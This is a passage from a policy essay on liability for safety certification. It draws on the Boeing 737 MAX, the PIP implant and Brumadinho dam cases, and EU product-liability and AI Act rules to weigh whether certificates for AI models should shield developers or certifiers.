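Congress could instead waive immunity for a short list of failures, such as skipping a compulsory test or miscopying a result. *Berkovitz* already removes one obstacle to these claims, because the discretionary function exception doesn't protect an agency that violates a mandatory rule. A useful waiver would also set aside the misrepresentation exception and create a federal duty of care, so that victims didn't have to find one in state law. A cap on damages would limit the cost to taxpayers. The agency would still be free to decide how many records to sample, but unless the statute itself required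 tests, the agency would have more reason than before to avoid making them compulsory.

Congress went further in 1976, when insurers refused to cover manufacturers of a new swine flu vaccine. It barred injured people from suing the manufacturers and let them sue the United States instead, and it set aside the discretionary function exception for claims based on the manufacturers' conduct. About 4,000 claims followed, many from people who had developed a form of paralysis. A similar law for AI would let the hospital sue the government for negligence over the missing test. Taxpayers would pay to protect the developer, which would give Congress a reason to be careful about which certificates should provide that protection.

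## The Boeing 737 MAX: a certified aircraft and two crashes

On March 8, 2017, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The certificate did not protect Boeing from lawsuits, and the company paid billions of dollars to the victims' families, its customers and the government. The FAA appears to have paid the families nothing, but foreign regulators stopped relying on its judgment that an American plane was safe.

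### The flight-control software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to rise when the plane was close to stalling. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down during normal flight, and again after the pilots corrected it.

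The most detailed technical account of the certification is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, and its safety assessment covered that version, Revision C of the requirements. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in Revision D. The FAA certified the plane with Revision E, and the team found no documented safety analysis of any version after C.

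Boeing's tests were also too mild. To show that pilots could handle a badly trimmed plane, Boeing moved the stabilizer at 0.2 degrees per second for three seconds, or 0.6 degrees. MCAS could move it at 0.27 degrees per second for about nine seconds, or 2.5 degrees. Boeing assumed that repeated failures would be no worse than one, because the pilots would restore the plane's balance each time.

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Bali fitted a faulty refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, MCAS pushed the nose down on the next flight, and an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and helped the crew. The plane took off without him the next morning, October 29, and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later with 189 people on board. Boeing was still redesigning MCAS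 when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

### Boeing's employees check Boeing's plane

At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 employees examined designs on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of 45 people supervised the unit. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and the office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five airliner programs.

The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that the plane met the rules. It later delegated more of the plans, along with the MCAS safety documents, which it had originally kept for its own review. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which didn't object to delegation itself, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's checks were adequate, and that the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

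Suppose Boeing's engineers miss one dangerous flaw in ten, and FAA engineers working independently would also miss one in ten. Together they would miss one in 100. But if the FAA looks only at what Boeing identifies as important, it will miss most of the same flaws as Boeing, and the combined rate will be close to one in ten.

Boeing had told the FAA early on that MCAS would rarely activate, so the FAA didn't examine it in detail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Boeing then failed to submit certification documents showing how much more strongly the revised MCAS could push the nose down, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The FAA was also partly at fault, because its staff involved in flight testing knew about the changes but the engineers responsible for certifying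 the plane did not, Courthouse News reports. Those engineers first reviewed MCAS in detail after the Lion Air crash, and some had never before seen a full picture of how it worked, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed also lacked accurate information about MCAS. Boeing had removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual and later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about the software.

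### A compliant airplane

The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The House committee's Democratic staff wrote that two crashes of "a compliant airplane" in under five months proved that the system was broken. Republicans on the committee called that report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But two of their leaders had also said, in a statement published by AJOT, that the FAA followed its process and had relied on assumptions it now needed to reconsider.

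The foreign and American experts were less sure that the plane complied with every rule, and asked the FAA to recheck its compliance with three. They also found a weakness in the rules. A company that modifies an approved plane has to reassess only the parts it changed and the areas those changes affect, which works for separate changes but can miss how they interact. The exemption in Illinois SB 3444 for models similar to earlier ones would have created the same gap for AI.

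Boeing also broke one of its own rules for safe design, which told engineers to try to eliminate a hazard, or add safeguards and warnings, before relying on pilots to deal with it. With MCAS, the engineers relied on pilots first. An auditor who compared the design with this rule might have found the problem. Checking adherence can therefore be valuable when a company's internal rules are good, as long as the auditor examines what the engineers did and the version the company is about to sell. An AI certifier could easily repeat the Revision C mistake by relying on tests of an early version of a model that the developer kept training.

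### Who paid

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Most of the money went to airlines that couldn't use their planes. A second agreement followed in 2025.

| Purpose | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
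|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programs | No set amount | $455 million |

The two payments for families come to about $2.7 million per victim, in addition to what Boeing paid to settle their lawsuits.

The first agreement was due to expire on January 7, 2024. Two days before, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided that May that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea. After Donald Trump returned to office, prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea and negotiated the second agreement. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he thought the law gave him no choice, but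 he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (quoted in Reuters, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

Dozens of families appealed and lost in March 2026. At the hearing, Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 other families supported the deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Paul Cassell, who represented the families who appealed, gives their side in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). O'Connor had ruled in 2022 that the passengers were victims of Boeing's crime because, if Boeing had told the truth, the FAA would have required training that would have prevented the crashes. He also found that prosecutors had broken the law by negotiating the 2021 agreement without consulting the families, but concluded he couldn't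 give them a remedy. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

Boeing settled most of the civil lawsuits privately. In November 2021, it accepted liability to the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight, and in return the families gave up punitive damages. Juries have since decided only how much Boeing owes. In the third such trial, the jury awarded the family of a UN engineer $29 million (Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

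The family of Samya Stumo, an American who died on the Ethiopian flight, also filed a claim with the FAA in April 2019, which the Federal Tort Claims Act requires before a lawsuit. No court appears to have ordered the government to pay any of the families. Under *Varig*, the government would not be liable for the FAA's decisions about what to delegate and how closely to supervise the delegated work, so a family would need to show that an official had skipped a mandatory step. That would be hard because the inspector general found that the FAA followed its process.

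Outsiders have also struggled to check the FAA's decision to let the redesigned plane fly again. A passengers' group, Flyers Rights, sued for the documents behind that decision, but in 2023 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them, largely because Boeing had supplied them in confidence.

### Why the certificate gave Boeing no protection

The federal aviation statute has a savings clause that preserves other legal remedies, including state tort claims, by making the statute's own remedies "in addition to any other remedies provided by law". The statute also directs the FAA to set "minimum standards" for aircraft, which suggests that a manufacturer may sometimes have to do more.

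*Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016) is the leading case on how a certificate affects a manufacturer's liability. David Sikkelee died in 2005 when his Cessna lost power and crashed soon after takeoff in North Carolina. His widow blamed the design of the engine and its carburetor. The trial judge ruled against her on most of her design claims, reasoning that the FAA's certificate proved the engine had met the federal standard of care.

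The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reversed that decision. It held that a certificate shows only that a design met the FAA's minimum standards, so states can still apply their own standards of care to manufacturers. It also reasoned that Congress would hardly have needed the 1994 law on older small planes if a certificate already blocked lawsuits over a plane's design.

The court left one defense open, for a manufacturer that couldn't obey both the FAA and state law. The engine maker, Lycoming, raised it, arguing that it couldn't change a certified design without the FAA's approval. In 2018 the same court rejected the defense two to one, because Lycoming could have asked for approval and nothing showed that the FAA would have refused. Generic drug makers had won with a similar argument in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, so another court might disagree. But aviation law has no counterpart to the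 clause that protected the device maker in *Riegel*.

No court decided whether the MAX's certificate protected Boeing from claims by the families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, because Boeing accepted liability first. Boeing could have offered the certificate as evidence that it had taken care, but that would have been unconvincing after it admitted deceiving the FAA.

### Liability without enough care

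Boeing knew that it would have to pay if its planes crashed, and it still cut corners. This is evidence that liability alone is not enough to make companies careful. But it doesn't show that immunity would be harmless, because nobody knows what Boeing would have done if it had been immune.

How strongly liability deters a company depends on the company's own estimate of the danger. Suppose redesigning MCAS before certification would have cost Boeing $500 million in delays, and a crash would cost it $20 billion. A manager who put the chance of a crash at 1 percent would expect to lose $200 million and leave the design alone. If the true chance was 50 percent, the expected loss was $10 billion, far more than the cost of the redesign. Making Boeing pay more for each crash would have changed the decision only if somebody had estimated the risk better. Boeing hadn't updated its safety analysis.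 The FAA might have corrected the estimate, but it had delegated the work back to Boeing.

Boeing was trying to catch up with a fuel-efficient Airbus, and House investigators found that schedule pressure "was visible to all Boeing employees" on the MAX program. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had good reason to present MCAS as a small change to a familiar plane. Certification added to that incentive, because a plane that regulators considered familiar needed less review and training. An AI developer would be similarly tempted to present a new model as a small change if a certificate for one model made it quicker to certify the next.

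The employees in Boeing's certification unit formally worked for the FAA, but Boeing paid them. The FAA found through interviews that they faced undue pressure. An employee with a question for the FAA normally had to try to resolve it inside Boeing first, and had to send Boeing a summary of any technical conversation with the agency. The verifiers that Governor Newsom has considered placing inside AI companies would at least have a different employer, but they would also need a way to speak to the government without going through the developer.

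It is harder to show that Boeing took less care because it relied on the FAA's approval, though there are some signs that it did. Boeing's assumption that pilots would react immediately came from FAA guidance, and Boeing didn't formally check whether the assumption still held once a failed sensor could set off MCAS along with several alarms. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the public that the MAX was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown, and the FAA's decision to let the plane keep flying made that claim easier to make. But a company that hides information from a regulator isn't simply trusting the regulator's judgment. Boeing's deception and the commercial pressure it faced are better documented than any complacency.

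The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and lawsuits by victims were only a small part of that. Most of the cost came from the grounding, which left Boeing compensating airlines and building planes it couldn't deliver. Boeing would still have faced that cost if it had been immune from victims' claims. An AI developer might not face anything comparable after an accident unless a regulator could stop it from offering the model.

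### The rest of the world stops waiting for the FAA

Other countries had usually followed the FAA's lead on American planes. After the Ethiopian crash, most of them didn't.

| Date in 2019 | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| March 11 | China and Indonesia grounded the MAX. The FAA told other regulators that the plane was still airworthy. |
| March 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union grounded it. The FAA said it had no basis for doing the same. |
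| March 13 | Canada grounded it, and the United States followed a few hours later. |

In December 2018, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the plane when satellite data showed that the two flights that crashed had moved in similar ways. The FAA could reasonably say that it was waiting for evidence linking the crashes, but its analysts' estimate had already given it reason to worry. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France rather than the United States.

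The FAA let the MAX return to service on November 18, 2020. Brazil followed within a week, but Canada and the European Union waited until January 2021, after their own reviews. European officials flew the plane themselves and added conditions. The officials let pilots silence a false stall warning, temporarily banned the autopilot for some precise approaches, and got Boeing to agree to add another source of angle-of-attack data later. China's airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, though the pandemic and the trade dispute with the United States probably contributed to the delay.

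Those extra reviews were sensible. In December 2020, Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. These tests were part of the work that was supposed to show the plane was ready. The staff also reported that senior FAA officials might have obstructed the inspector general's review.

### The 2020 reforms and Boeing's delegated powers

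Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and can fine a company that interferes with those employees. It must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before the FAA delegates decisions about critical new features.

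The act set a two-year deadline after which the FAA couldn't certify a new airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew. Boeing missed the deadline for two more versions of the MAX, and in 2022 Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. The FAA certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls and the safety assessments, the areas where it had previously depended on Boeing. The larger MAX 10 followed on October 20, with an improved angle-of-attack system. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) calls it the first airliner certified to the full extent of the 2020 act.

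The FAA also took back some of Boeing's powers. A type certificate approves a design, while an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual plane is safe to fly when it leaves the factory. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue them again in alternating weeks. Boeing got the power back in full on July 20, 2026, after the FAA (2026) found that production quality was similar in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the FAA did.

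Alternating weeks allowed a fairer comparison than most regulators make, but the announcement gave no figures, and Boeing knew in advance which weeks were its own. The comparison also tested how well Boeing builds planes, whereas MCAS was a design mistake, so it is little evidence that Boeing would now report a dangerous design change or that the FAA would notice one. The MAX 7 review is better evidence on that point, though the FAA was describing its own work.

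### How far trust has recovered

Regulators around the world allow the MAX to fly again, airlines are using it, and the MAX 10 alone has 1,555 orders. The orders are good evidence that airlines expect to be able to fly it. They are weaker evidence of how much airlines trust the FAA, because Airbus's long waiting list leaves airlines few alternatives.

The FAA acted faster after the Alaska Airlines accident. It grounded the affected planes the next day, before foreign regulators had to decide for themselves, and then limited how many MAX planes Boeing could build each month.

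The problem of independence inside Boeing lasted much longer. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 act reported that Boeing employees who did the FAA's work could still face retaliation for raising concerns. In May 2025, the FAA renewed their unit's authority for three years. Four months later, it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials. The proposed fine is small compared with a $1 million discount on every plane in a large order. The inspector general's website still lists two of the 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, including the one to fix the rule on modified planes.

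Foreign regulators have the most experience of judging the FAA's work, and they still accept it less readily than they did before 2019. European officials now examine more of the critical parts of new Boeing designs themselves. If they relied on the FAA's findings again for a design as novel as MCAS, that would be stronger evidence of restored trust than a return to service or a full order book.

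## European certificates: the PIP implants, the Brumadinho dam and the new liability rules

In Europe, private companies do much of the certification work, as the FAA does for American aircraft, but they don't have the FAA's immunity. Victims of two disasters have sued separate German certifiers, TÜV Rheinland over breast implants and TÜV SÜD over a dam in Brazil. French courts have made TÜV Rheinland pay, while a Munich court has not yet ruled in the TÜV SÜD case.

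### What TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold nearly half a million defective breast implants between 2001 and 2010 and exported 84 percent of its output, according to W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026). To save money, it had filled them with industrial silicone unapproved for medical use, and many of them ruptured. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports. PIP went out of business, and its founder received a four-year prison sentence.

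PIP could sell the implants in the EU because TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, had certified the company. A notified body is an organization that an EU member state authorizes to assess whether products meet EU requirements. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body.

TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system (its procedures for designing, making and checking implants). The approval allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants, which also helped it sell them outside Europe. DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) reports that TÜV Rheinland argued its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to test the implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits.

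A certificate that an AI developer follows its safety framework would have the same weakness. A certifier that sees only the records the developer prepares for it can catch honest mistakes but will probably miss fraud.

### The duty to act on warning signs

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't using the approved silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body.

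A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine implants or read business records, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to fulfill its obligations, which included making sure that the manufacturer followed its approved quality system. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients. It let each country decide when patients could claim damages from a notified body, as long as the country's rules didn't make such claims practically impossible or treat them worse than similar claims under its own law.

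A certifier that must investigate only when it has evidence of a problem has a reason not to look for evidence. Suppose an AI developer's logs list tests of a model on ten practice networks, but its cloud computing bills show that it paid for only six. Under the *Schmitt* rule, a certifier that never asked for the bills would have done nothing wrong. If an employee had warned it that the logs were false, it would have had to investigate.

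The EU partly fixed this for medical devices. Under a regulation it adopted in April 2017, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit to the manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples. This also helps victims in court, because it is much easier to prove that a certifier skipped a compulsory visit than that it ignored a warning.

### Different results in France and Germany

Before *Schmitt*, every German court that ruled on the implants found TÜV Rheinland not liable, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Schmitt herself lost in June 2017, because the German court saw no warning signs that TÜV Rheinland should have acted on. The same court accepted in 2020 that a notified body can owe patients damages if it breaches its duties, but no German court appears to have ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay a patient.

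French courts took much longer to reach a settled answer. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable whether or not PIP had deceived it. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, and its ruling would have forced about 1,700 women to repay their compensation. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the reversal in 2018, according to the Jersey Evening Post, which puts the original award at €5.7 million. DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021) reports that at the retrial in May 2021, the Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent and about 2,700 women entitled to compensation, but rejected many other claims. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer objected that the decision contradicted both *Schmitt* and a ruling by another French appeals court four months earlier.

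The Cour de cassation settled most of the dispute in May 2023, when it held that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of "control, prudence and vigilance" (translated from Le Quotidien du Médecin). In two rulings in 2024, it added that a certifier could be liable for not making unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, which could have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*). A duty to inspect when the facts call for it is easy to reconcile with *Schmitt*, but a duty to make unannounced inspections is harder to reconcile, unless French law can require more of a careful professional than the EU's medical device rules did.

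The sums have grown as the courts moved from advance payments to full compensation:

- In a case with about 20,000 victims from 14 countries, a Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay each plaintiff €3,000, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*.
- In February 2023, an appeals court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).
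- On January 29, 2026, the Toulon commercial court made the first final awards, of between €6,000 and €47,000, to 371 women. The women's lawyer expects more such decisions over the next two years, as Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* reports.

If all 20,000 women eventually received the 2023 average, TÜV Rheinland would owe about €330 million. It is still in business, which is some evidence that certifiers can survive without immunity. But it is far larger than the specialist groups that test AI models.

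Of the 371 women, 341 were British. They won in France, where PIP had been based, with claims that a German court might well have rejected. An AI certifier whose certificate covered the whole EU would face the same uncertainty, because the EU has no common rule on when certifiers must compensate victims.

### A dam with a safety factor of 1.09

On January 25, 2019, a dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale and held back tailings, the wet waste left over from processing ore. More than 13 million cubic meters of tailings poured out, killing 270 people. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable four months earlier.

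The declaration relied on a safety factor of 1.09, according to *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). A safety factor is the strength of the dam's material divided by the stress on it, so a dam fails if the number falls below 1. The usual benchmark for this type of failure is 1.3. If the material were 10 percent weaker than the engineers thought, a dam rated at 1.3 would be at 1.17 and would hold, while one rated at 1.09 would be at 0.98 and would collapse.

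Prosecutors in Minas Gerais accuse the subsidiary of issuing a false report. They obtained internal emails from May 2018 suggesting that its staff and a German manager knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale (Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho*, 2026). Victims suing TÜV SÜD say the messages included warnings that it might lose contracts with Vale if it refused to certify the dam (TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*). TÜV SÜD also allegedly switched to a faulty calculation method that let it declare the dam safe (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*). The prosecutors also say other certifiers had already pointed out risks at the dam. If so, Vale found a lenient certifier, which Gabriel Weil expects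 AI developers to try to do as well.

TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. It says that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that the declarations complied with Brazilian law and technical standards, and that government inspectors found no safety problem two months before the collapse. The inspection doesn't help TÜV SÜD's case much unless the inspectors repeated the stability calculation.

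The US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), charged Vale with manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates since 2016. The case was about what Vale had told its investors. Vale settled for about $56 million without admitting or denying the charges, according to Claims Journal's *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million* (2023).

### The lawsuit in Munich

Two Brazilian towns and 1,456 survivors and relatives are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million in Munich, where it has its headquarters. The case began in 2019, and a settlement attempt failed in 2021. The German judges will apply Brazilian law, because under EU rules such claims usually fall under the law of the place where the harm occurred. They appointed an expert from a Max Planck Institute to explain that law, and a professor of geotechnical engineering will advise them on whether the dam's safety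 factor of 1.09 was high enough.

The Brumadinho victims have an argument about causation that people harmed by an AI system with a voluntary certificate would lack. A Brazilian mining company must submit a stability declaration for each dam twice a year, and must stop operating the dam if it doesn't have one. The victims argue that if TÜV SÜD's subsidiary had refused to issue the declaration, the authorities would have evacuated the area and miners would have stayed away. TÜV SÜD replies that nobody has conclusively shown that its certificate caused the collapse. That is true, since a refusal wouldn't have made the dam stronger, but the victims need to show only that fewer people would have been below it.

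The court must also decide whether the parent company is responsible for the declarations its Brazilian subsidiary signed. TÜV SÜD says engineers in Brazil prepared them and the parent had no part in issuing them. In December 2026 the judges began questioning two Brazilian engineers and a German one to find out what the German had known. The victims' lawyer says that Brazilian staff showed the German engineer a presentation about their concerns, and that the company then decided to certify the dam. One of the Brazilians testified that he and the German hadn't discussed technical questions (Antenne Bayern, *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*), but he also said that staff had regarded the German as a kind of superior (finanzen.net, *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*). Both Brazilians contradicted the victims on a central point (Peters, *Die 600-Millionen-Euro-Klage gegen den TÜV*). The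 court will probably not rule before 2027.

An AI verifier could use the same structure, with a small local subsidiary signing certificates while its parent kept the profits. A government that licensed verifiers could prevent this by requiring the parent to guarantee the subsidiary's debts or the subsidiary to carry enough insurance.

The criminal cases are also slow. Prosecutors in Minas Gerais charged two companies and 16 people in February 2020, but disputes over which court should hear the case lasted years, and the hearings began only in February 2026. They are due to run until May 2027, according to *Factsheet Brumadinho* (2026) by ECCHR, a human rights group that supported a criminal complaint in Germany. German prosecutors have investigated a TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 without charging him, and in January 2029 it will be too late to charge him (ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*).

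These delays weaken the threat of liability. Suppose a certifier will earn €5 million in profit from a client if it signs a doubtful certificate, and nothing if it refuses. It thinks the dam has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, that the victims would then claim €600 million, and that they would have an even chance of winning. The expected cost of signing is €3 million. If the certifier wouldn't have to pay for ten years, that cost falls to about €1.5 million in today's money, at an interest rate of 7 percent. A certifier that cared only about money would sign. A government could change this calculation by choosing the certifier itself, so that the certifier wouldn't lose its next contract by refusing a certificate.

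### Compliance under the new Product Liability Directive

People injured by an AI model in the EU will often do better to sue the developer than a certifier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

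Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, mainly death, injury, and damage to private property or data. If the hospital in the earlier example were in France, it couldn't use the directive to recover its lost $40 million. A patient injured because of the shutdown could claim compensation if the court considered the model defective. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the criminals' role wouldn't reduce what the developer owed the patient. European courts have yet to decide whether a model is defective because criminals can easily misuse it.

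Violating a safety requirement counts for more in court than complying with one, as in American negligence law. Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product was defective if the victim shows that it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A manufacturer that complied gets no matching presumption that its product was not defective. Under Article 7, compliance is only evidence of safety, which the court considers along with everything else, such as how people could be expected to use the product.

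If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, including bad audits, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but the technical complexity of the case makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Article 11 does provide one defense based on compliance. A manufacturer isn't liable if the defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". This covers a product with a dangerous feature that the law required. For example, a law might force developers to publish the exact instructions that control their models' safeguards, and criminals might use those instructions to get around the safeguards. A developer could then use the defense, because it couldn't have removed the danger without breaking the law.

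The defense wouldn't cover the developer's failure to run the test with hacking software, because no law prevented the developer from running it. Wyeth lost the American case over its drug label for much the same reason.

Manufacturers also have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A clean certificate doesn't prove this, because it shows only that one certifier found nothing. The defense wouldn't cover the risk of hackers using hacking software, since anyone in the business would have known about it.

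A member state couldn't offer developers Dean Ball's safe harbor against these claims, because Article 15 forbids national laws that limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability under the directive. The previous directive, from 1985, let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products with the same defect at €70 million or more, but the new one removed that option.

### What the AI Act's standards and code of practice prove

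The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale accidents and misuse. No notified body certifies that they have done so. The European Commission supervises them directly and can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer has two main ways to show the Commission that it complies. One is to follow a harmonized standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. The Commission must then presume that the developer meets the obligations the standard covers, which lawyers call a presumption of conformity. Following a cybersecurity standard, for example, wouldn't show that the developer had tested its model properly.

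Until a suitable standard exists, developers can rely on the general-purpose AI code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, developers commit to writing a safety framework, following it and reporting serious incidents. Following the code carries less weight than following a standard. It helps a developer demonstrate compliance but, according to the code, isn't conclusive evidence of it. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

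Neither route protects a developer from victims' claims. The AI Act preserves existing rights to compensation, so the EU gives developers no immunity for following its code. Illinois SB 3444 would have given them immunity just for agreeing to that code. The table compares the effects on the Commission and on the injured patient's claim under the Product Liability Directive.

| What the developer did | Before the Commission | Against the injured patient |
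|---|---|---|
| Signed the code but ignored it | Little help; the Commission can investigate and fine it | No protection |
| Followed the code | Good evidence of compliance, but not conclusive | Some evidence that the model was safe |
| Followed a harmonized standard | Presumption that it met the obligations the standard covers | Stronger evidence, but not a defense |
| Broke a mandatory safety requirement | Possible fine | Presumption of a defect, if the requirement was meant to prevent that harm |

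Following a harmonized standard might still help the developer indirectly. If the patient claimed that the model violated the AI Act, the developer could cite the presumption of conformity to argue that it didn't. That would make it harder for the patient to get a presumption of defectiveness, but the patient could still prove the defect directly.

The last row may also help patients less than it seems to, because a developer could argue that many of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models aren't product safety requirements. Those rules concern what the developer must do, such as assessing risks, rather than how safe the model must be. The patient would reply that the EU wrote them to prevent this kind of harm. Breaking a promise in the code wouldn't be enough by itself, because the code is voluntary.

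The hospital's claim for lost income would depend on national negligence law. French law generally allows people to recover purely financial losses caused by someone else's carelessness, while German law is much more restrictive, so the hospital's chances could depend on which country it was in. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

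Notified bodies do assess some high-risk systems under the AI Act, such as AI in medical devices. They must carry liability insurance unless their government accepts the liability or does the assessments itself. But the Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain liable, not certifiers. A patient seeking compensation from a notified body that had wrongly approved an AI system would have to prove fault under national law, as the women with PIP implants had to.

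## AI safety institutes: what a certificate would put at risk

TÜV Rheinland is paying compensation for its mistakes. UK AISI and CAISI would probably pay little if they issued a wrong certificate, because victims find it hard to sue a government certifier. But the institutes need developers' cooperation to test the most advanced models, and other governments use their results only if they trust the institutes. Issuing a certificate would put that trust at risk, and so far both institutes have avoided it.

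### What the institutes claim for their tests

Three months after its launch, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that its evaluations weren't comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It gives developers feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy" and takes no responsibility for their decisions to release a model. It describes itself as a secondary check, not a regulator. Now called the AI Security Institute, it denies that its tests are "government safety certificates" and adds, "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model."

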